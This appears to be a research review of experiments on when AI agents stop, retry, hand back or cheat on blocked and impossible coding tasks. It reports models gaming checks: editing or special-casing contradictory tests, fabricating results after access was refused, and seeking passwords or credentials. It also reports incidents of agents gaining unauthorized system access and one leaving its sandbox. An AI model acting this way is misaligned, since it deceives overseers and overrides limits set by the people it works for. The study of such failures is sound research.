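The clearest evidence that reward can remove a habit of stopping comes from mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO, to train four models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable problems, such as ones missing a necessary number.

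After training, three of the four models refused at most 9% of the unanswerable questions in each of three test sets. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, refused 16% in one set and none in the others. In some cases, the refusal rate had fallen by more than 80%. The reward explains this quite well, because all the training problems had answers, so "I don't know" always earned 0, while an attempt sometimes earned 1. The same comparison applies to stopping or continuing after a failed test.

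In a second version, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing them. The table shows the share of unanswerable problems in the researchers' own test set that each model refused, and each model's accuracy on 40 ordinary competition problems.

| Model | Refused, ordinary training | Refused, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with 10% unanswerable |
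|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |

After the training, the three larger models also began again to refuse unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live, although every unanswerable training problem was mathematical. The smallest model barely learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems.

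Some loss of accuracy is to be expected from this reward. Suppose a model thinks that a problem is unanswerable with probability $w$, and would otherwise solve it with probability $s$. Refusing earns $w$ on average and answering earns $(1-w)s$, so refusing is better when

$$w > \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

A model that solves 70% of such problems should refuse once $w$ passes 41%, but one that solves 25% should refuse once it passes 20%. Even a mild suspicion is therefore enough to justify refusing hard problems. A language model wrote the unanswerable versions in the training data, and about 13% of those in a hand-checked sample were faulty.

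This experiment bears on the prediction about adding impossible tasks to training. The three larger models gave up more readily, which fits the search-value account and not the rate account. But the researchers also began rewarding refusals, so the result is also compatible with the sequential account. A cleaner test would add the impossible problems without rewarding refusals. Each model also gave only one answer per problem, so it never had to decide whether to continue after failing.

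### How much to pay for stopping

If refusals earn a reward, its size matters. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme from earlier work that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer that is right with probability $p$ earns $2p-1$ on average, so the model should abstain whenever $p$ is below 50%. This rule is harsh for a task that allows retries. In the earlier example with 20% impossible tasks, the first attempt had a 24% chance of success, so if each attempt counted as a final answer, the agent should abstain without trying.

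*TIAR* instead bases the reward for abstaining on the results of the other attempts in the group. The reward is +1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed, so the model is penalized for abstaining on easy questions and rewarded for abstaining on those it can't answer.

Both schemes can produce an update on an impossible question if at least one episode in the group abstains. With seven wrong answers and one abstention, GRPO gives the abstention the same advantage under either scheme as it would give a single success in a group of eight. A model that never abstains gets no update from these questions, so a developer may first have to show it some examples of abstaining.

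These rewards apply to a finished response, whereas *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a stop action that a model can choose at any point in its reasoning. Stopping earns a fixed reward above 0 and at most 1. Leaving aside a term that keeps the model close to its earlier version, the model should stop when its chance of eventually being right falls below that reward. This is the closest training counterpart to the prediction about an explicit way to hand a task back. An agent could apply the same rule after each failed test, but the method deals with a model's reasoning, not with repeated attempts with outside feedback.

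An agent that hands a task back to the user also needs to ask for the right thing, and an outcome reward may not teach it to do that. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B in two settings where an agent has to gather missing information before it answers. The model's reward rose during training, but its choices about what information to seek stopped improving and often got worse. An agent trained only on final results could therefore succeed more often and still be poor at telling a user which permission or file it needs.

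## Controlled tests with blocked and impossible tasks

Most of the training experiments gave models tasks they could in principle solve. *Knowing When to Stop* comes closer to an extinction test. Chen and colleagues took coding tasks that agents can solve and added faults to their environments, so that in many runs no attempt could succeed. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, has 102 bug-repair tasks from ten Python projects. Eight models worked on each task in its normal state and with every fault that applied to it, both with and without a tool for asking a human for help. This produced 19,371 usable runs.

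Each run had a limit of 80 steps. When nothing was wrong, or when the fault cleared by itself, 98.5% of runs finished within the limit, so an agent that uses all 80 steps is usually stuck.

Six of the twelve faults are lasting barriers. The agent can't read the source code, can't change it, has a read-only disk, has a full disk, needs a package it can't install, or loses its *sandbox*, the isolated environment where its commands run. Three other faults block only testing, so the agent can still write a repair and report it as untested. Two are temporary and clear after one or two failed calls. In the twelfth, the bug the agent is supposed to fix is already gone.

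### When has an agent seen enough?

Chen and colleagues wrote a card for each fault, which the agent never sees, listing the observations that should convince it that it needs outside help. A program compares the card with every call and every output. Let $\ell_t$ be the longest unbroken run of matching failures up to step $t$, and let $k$ be the number of failures that the card requires. The evidence step is

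$$t^* = \min\{t : \ell_t \ge k,\ d_t = 1,\ r_t = 1\},$$

where $d_t$ becomes 1 once the agent has seen a sign of the cause, and $r_t$ becomes 1 once it has tried any repair that the card demands.

For a read-only disk, one error message is enough because it names the cause. If the source code belongs to another user account, the agent must have had an edit refused and either seen who owns the files or tried and failed to change their permissions. If a package is missing, the agent must have tried and failed to install it. For a lost sandbox, the agent must have seen three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of this fault returns the same error twice and then recovers.

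A task isn't necessarily hopeless after the evidence step. In a follow-up experiment on other tasks, one model produced a correct repair in 46 of 90 scored runs despite a missing package, so some work after the evidence step can be useful when a package is missing. That fault accounts for only 264 of the 4,344 matched pairs of runs with lasting barriers. Under the other five barriers, none of the follow-up runs passed the official tests until the researchers had restored the environment.

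### What agents did next

Without the help tool, agents reached the evidence step in 98.6% of runs with lasting barriers, at step 7.5 on average. They then made an average of 38.9 more calls. Only 20.3% of runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34.0% used the whole budget.

These averages combine very different models. The arrows in the table lead from runs without the help tool to runs with it.

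| Model | Normal tasks repaired | Calls after the evidence step | Runs that used up the budget | Runs that asked for help, if they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 11 → 4 | 0% → 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 10 → 2 | 0% → 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 56 → 14 | 40.5% → 0.5% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 60 → 29 | 48.8% → 12.2% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 66 → 36 | 90.4% → 25.8% | 69% |
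| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 68 → 23 | 87.1% → 13.8% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | 22 → 18 | 0.6% → 0.4% | 49% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | 15 → 14 | 0.6% → 0% | 20% |

Skill at repairing code doesn't explain the differences. The two best models and the two worst hardly ever ran out of steps, while the four in between often did. The budget also prevents us from measuring how much failure it takes to make these models stop, which would be the most useful number for comparing the accounts of persistence. If Kimi K2.5 is still working at step 80, we know only that it tolerates at least that much failure.

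When the sandbox disappeared early, Kimi K2.5 mostly repeated its earlier calls, while Haiku rarely did. Yet Kimi K2.5 made an average of 71 further calls after the evidence step, and Haiku made 74, so what makes an agent continue may be separate from what makes it repeat itself. The share of exact repeats was 73% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 5% or less for the GPT and Qwen models. Repeating a call is a sensible first response to a connection error, and it works on the third try in the temporary version of the fault. These shares come only from the lost sandbox, where no command could have worked, and may not hold for other faults.

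The runs in which the bug was already gone are a problem for the sequential account, which says that failures in the context make the agent continue. Nothing in the environment was broken in these runs, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the step limit in 55% of them, more often than under lasting barriers. Kimi K2.5 reached it in 42% and Haiku in 36%. On the normal tasks, no model reached it in more than 5% of runs. Perhaps the agents looked for the bug, couldn't reproduce it and treated that as a failure. If not, they kept working without the cue that the sequential account requires.

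### Adding a handoff tool

Chen and colleagues added the help tool with instructions to use it for lasting problems with the environment. The tool ends the run and files a ticket describing the problem, what the agent tried and what it needs. In matched pairs of runs, the average number of calls after the evidence step fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share that ended within ten steps of the evidence rose from 20.3% to 45.7%.

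The agents acted on the barrier sooner, but they don't seem to have recognized it any sooner, since the average evidence step stayed at 7.5. Their success on normal tasks hardly changed, at 60.8% without the tool and 61.3% with it.

Nobody retrained the models for this comparison, so an agent's persistence can't be a fixed number of tries set during training. It depends on the options available to the agent. The search-value account predicts this if handing a task back has some value, while the sequential account gives less reason to expect it.

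However, the result doesn't rule out learned cues. An agent could have a strong learned tendency to continue after failure and still follow an explicit instruction to stop. The agents without the tool could also stop honestly by calling "task complete" and marking the work as unverified. The GPT and Qwen models did so in most of their runs with lasting barriers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in about half and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 29%. Only Haiku and Kimi K2.5 rarely did, perhaps because "task complete" is an odd thing to report when the agent hasn't changed any lines. Some persistence remained even with the tool, as Haiku still made an average of 36 calls after the evidence step.

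The type of fault made a large difference. Here an acceptable ending means the agent stopped and marked its work as unverified or, if it had a tool for it, asked for help.

| Lasting barrier | Acceptable ending, no tool | Acceptable ending, with tool | Asked for help, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox lost early | 74.5% | 94.0% | about 88% |
| Disk full | 58.0% | 95.8% | about 78% |
| Source unreadable | 54.7% | 98.7% | about 88% |
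| Disk read-only | 52.8% | 86.0% | about 73% |
| Package unavailable | 43.9% | 39.8% | about 1% |
| Source write-protected | 17.9% | 72.9% | about 58% |

Without the tool, agents ended acceptably most often when they had lost the sandbox and least often when only the source code was write-protected. After losing the sandbox, an agent gets the same error whatever it tries. When only the source is write-protected, every other command still works, so the agent always has something else to try. This pattern fits the search-value account quite well, although the agents may also have overestimated what those other commands could achieve.

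The strangest result is for the missing package. Agents with the tool asked for help in only two of 264 runs, although a missing package was a lasting barrier like the others. Programmers often encounter missing packages and usually just install them. The sequential and imitation accounts could both explain why an agent keeps going after such a familiar error. But the follow-up experiment showed that the agent could still write a correct repair without the package, so continuing may have been the better choice.

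Some agents also made improper requests to guess passwords, read protected credentials or disable existing tests. Chen and colleagues counted these requests whether or not the environment refused them. In pairs where both runs reached the evidence step, 3.89% of runs without the tool made such a request after that step, compared with 0.68% of runs with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash made them most often, in 18% of its runs without the tool.

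All of these requests came after the evidence step, which is partly to be expected because the step came so early that most of each run followed it. Shorter runs also leave fewer chances for a bad request, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A rough correction is to divide the number of runs with such a request by the number of calls after the evidence step. This gives about 1 per 1,000 calls without the tool and about 0.4 with it. But if agents make such requests mainly late in a run, ending runs earlier would lower this rate too.

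Most of the tickets would probably have been useful to a person. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the eight models in the test, graded 3,149 of them without being shown which model had written each one, and rated 74.1% as containing enough information to act on. However, 509 of the tickets were its own, and those got the best grades. Nearly all the tickets named the barrier and the help needed. When a ticket fell short, it was usually because the agent had not said clearly what it had already changed or tested. Nobody compared these grades with human judgments, but they suggest that agents that stop can usually say which permission or file they need.

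### Giving up too early

An agent that asked for help after its first error would do very well under lasting barriers but worse under temporary faults. In one temporary fault, the sandbox rejects two calls and then works normally. When agents had the help tool, they handed the task back in ten of the 816 runs that had this fault, nine with GPT-5.6 Terra and one with Kimi K2.5. The agents had changed nothing in those ten runs, and all ten failed the final tests. Across both temporary faults, Terra's success rate was 63.7% with the tool and 70.1% without it.

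Terra's nine early handoffs also all came in runs where the first error was from the file-editing tool. Terra gave up in nine of the 15 such runs, but in none of the 87 runs where the first error came from the command line. The underlying fault was the same in both cases and lasted two calls.

That looks like a response to a cue, because the source of the error made no difference to the chance of recovery. However, Terra's earlier actions determined which tool failed first, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways. Agents that carried on after an editing error also didn't need to use the editor again. In ten of 14 such runs by Terra and Kimi K2.5, the agent switched to the command line, and five of those ten runs passed the tests.

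The effort saved elsewhere outweighs ten failures in 816 runs. But this fault cleared very quickly, and a service that stays down for ten calls would be a harder test of whether agents with a handoff tool give up too soon.

### Reminding an agent of what it has seen

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the help tool, so Chen and colleagues tried a different aid on 102 other coding tasks. The program around the model checked for telling combinations of errors, such as a refused edit, a different file owner and a refused permission change, all for the same file. When it found one, it listed these observations in a message to the agent, with a request to review what it could still do. It also supplied a ticket already filled in with the errors and attempted commands.

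Across five lasting barriers, the share of runs with a handoff rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The researchers then repaired the environment and let the agent use its remaining steps. The share of tasks it eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

Most of the change came from two faults. Handoffs rose from four to 79 in 102 runs when the source was write-protected, and from 12 to 51 when it was unreadable. The lost sandbox served as a natural control because the program never sent a reminder for connection errors. Handoffs for that fault stayed about the same, at 62 and 59.

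The errors in the reminder were already in the agent's context. An agent that correctly estimated its chances from everything it had seen would not have needed to see them again. At least for this model, behavior therefore depends on how the context presents the evidence, as well as on the evidence itself. But the message also mentioned the possibility of handing off, and the ticket contributed to the effect. The experiment tested the list of errors and the handoff option together, so the list may not explain the whole effect.

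### The same error in a different place

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested the effect of error presentation more directly. They gave language models 60 invented situations in which a tool call had just failed. Some errors were temporary, so the model should repeat the call. Others named a value that the model should correct. The rest were permanent, so the model should stop and tell the user.

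When a temporary error appeared in the tool's output, as errors usually do, five of the six models in the main experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never repeated it. These were fairly small open models, and they retried too little, so not all language models retry constantly.

The researchers then removed the failed call from the context and described it in a note at the end of the user's message. The same five models now responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time. But this change made Llama-3.1-8B keep calling the tool after permanent errors, even when the researchers added to the note that retrying could not help. When they also added "Do not call any tool again", it still stopped in none of 60 cases. When a new user message came after the failed call instead, it stopped in 59 of 60.

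Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from the same family, behaved similarly. It stopped after 95% of permanent errors in the usual arrangement, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new message. The model could read the error in all three arrangements.

Several of the accounts predict that an agent will try more often if the record of its failures disappears during a test. The two Llama models did, but the missing record is probably not the whole reason. Across all the models, removing the failed call made a difference of less than four percentage points when the note came in a new message. The note's position seems to have mattered more than whether the failed call was still in the record.

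In a small test with a coding agent, the change affected whether the agent made things up. The agent had to fetch data from a service, write the result to a file and test it. In one condition the service refused access, so any result file would be a fabrication. Each of two Qwen models did six tasks per condition:

| Model and arrangement | Average requests to the service | Runs with a fabricated result | Runs that reported the refusal |
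|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, usual | 7.7 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, added note | 1 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, usual | 3.8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, added note | 1 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The note moved the error and added the advice that neither retrying nor changing the request would fix the problem, so this test can't separate the effect of the error's position from the effect of the advice. When the failure was temporary, Qwen3-32B passed all six tasks with the note and three without it, but Qwen3-8B passed two with it and three without. With six tasks per condition, a difference of one task means very little.

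In their invented situations, Woo and colleagues placed the same advice either in a new user message or at the end of the tool's output. Most models did better with it in the user message. This fits the idea that cues control what an agent does after a failure, much as Capaldi's rats responded to a memory only in surroundings like those where they had stored it. But it doesn't show that the models learned the cue from failures followed by success. They may give more weight to a user's message than to a tool's output, regardless of what either contains. To test the sequential account, researchers would need to control where errors appeared during training.

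### Tests that no correct program can pass

An agent has a legitimate reason to stop when its environment blocks the task or when the tests are faulty, but with faulty tests it can also cheat to pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In one version, they changed the expected answer in a single test. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing test by requiring a different answer. An agent can pass the altered tests only by cheating, for example by editing them or by writing code that recognizes a particular test and returns the answer needed to pass it.

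The version with two conflicting tests closely resembles the leap-year task in which every edit must fail on 1900. It could help distinguish an agent that responds to familiar errors from one that estimates its chances. But *ImpossibleBench* reports how often agents cheated, not how long they kept trying honestly, and its main setup made them continue for a fixed number of turns.

Even when strictly instructed to stop and report faulty tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects that had one altered test, and on 54% of those with conflicting tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming problems with one altered test. The figures for the real projects are somewhat noisy because some alterations broke the test file itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later excluded those tasks, which were 54 of the 348 with one altered test and 66 of the 348 with conflicting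 tests.

In one of two *ImpossibleBench* experiments relevant to persistence, Zhong and colleagues compared agents that could submit only once with agents that could submit repeatedly and see which tests had failed. On average across the models, repeated submissions raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and cheating on tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But agents with more submissions also have more opportunities to cheat, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the failures themselves had any effect.

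The other experiment let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human. On tasks with conflicting tests, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. As with the handoff tool, adding an option greatly changed some models' behavior without retraining. The effect is harder to interpret here because the agents previously had no way to leave the loop of submissions and feedback.

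In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Claude models on the short programming problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. In an unplanned analysis, Ghosh found that agents were no more likely to cheat after longer strings of failed test runs. The length of the string separated cheating runs from the others with a score of 0.517, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent cheated in its first version of the code, before it ran any tests.

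So these agents mostly cheated because they had read the contradictory test, not because they had failed repeatedly. But cheating isn't the same as retrying, and an agent's honest attempts could still depend on how often it has failed.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found some evidence that models cheat more when their instructions describe repeated failure. They gave five models 20 small tasks, each with one contradictory test. Three of the models cheated, in 68% of runs with ordinary instructions and in 86% when the instructions used repeated failure as pressure. This comparison was exploratory. The planned analysis combined the repeated-failure condition with a threat to shut the model down, and its result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The failures were also fictional, described in the instructions rather than occurring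 during the run.

In the same study, Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 runs, but in *Truthgate* it cheated on 43% of tasks with one altered test. The tasks and instructions differed, and evidently that was enough to change its behavior substantially. A single cheating rate is therefore weak evidence of a model's general tendencies, and the same is probably true of a single measure of persistence.

### Training for completion as an explanation

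In 2026, agents also exceeded their limits outside controlled experiments. The best-known case is from July, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ozer and Nti also mention an OpenAI agent that accessed an Australian Medicare website without being instructed to, and a test version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that left its sandbox. They describe the agents in the Hugging Face case as looking for ways to improve their evaluation scores. If that is right, the case resembles cheating on a test more than endlessly retrying a blocked task.

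Chen and colleagues cite the Hugging Face case as the most prominent example of a wider problem, which they attribute to training for completion. They argue that an agent optimized to finish tasks will keep trying after its attempts have stopped making progress. This is plausible because an outcome reward gives an agent no reason to stop while any chance of success remains, and because in Song and colleagues' experiment, training on solvable mathematics problems nearly eliminated a model's tendency to answer that it didn't know.

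ImpasseBench doesn't test the explanation. Chen and colleagues compared models, faults and tools, but never two versions of one model with different training, and developers disclose little about how they trained the commercial models among the eight tested. If training for completion is the cause, something else must explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never used up its budget under a lasting barrier while Kimi K2.5 did so in 87% of runs. Perhaps OpenAI also rewarded its models for stopping, or included impossible tasks in their training, but the benchmark can't show that.

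Training for completion is also a broader explanation than Capaldi's. It could make agents persist because failures became cues to continue, as in Capaldi's theory, because the agents overestimate their chances, or because they copied example runs that always ended in success. ImpasseBench would suit a comparison of one model before and after reinforcement learning, because researchers could count both versions' further attempts from the evidence step, even if one version took longer to find the fault.
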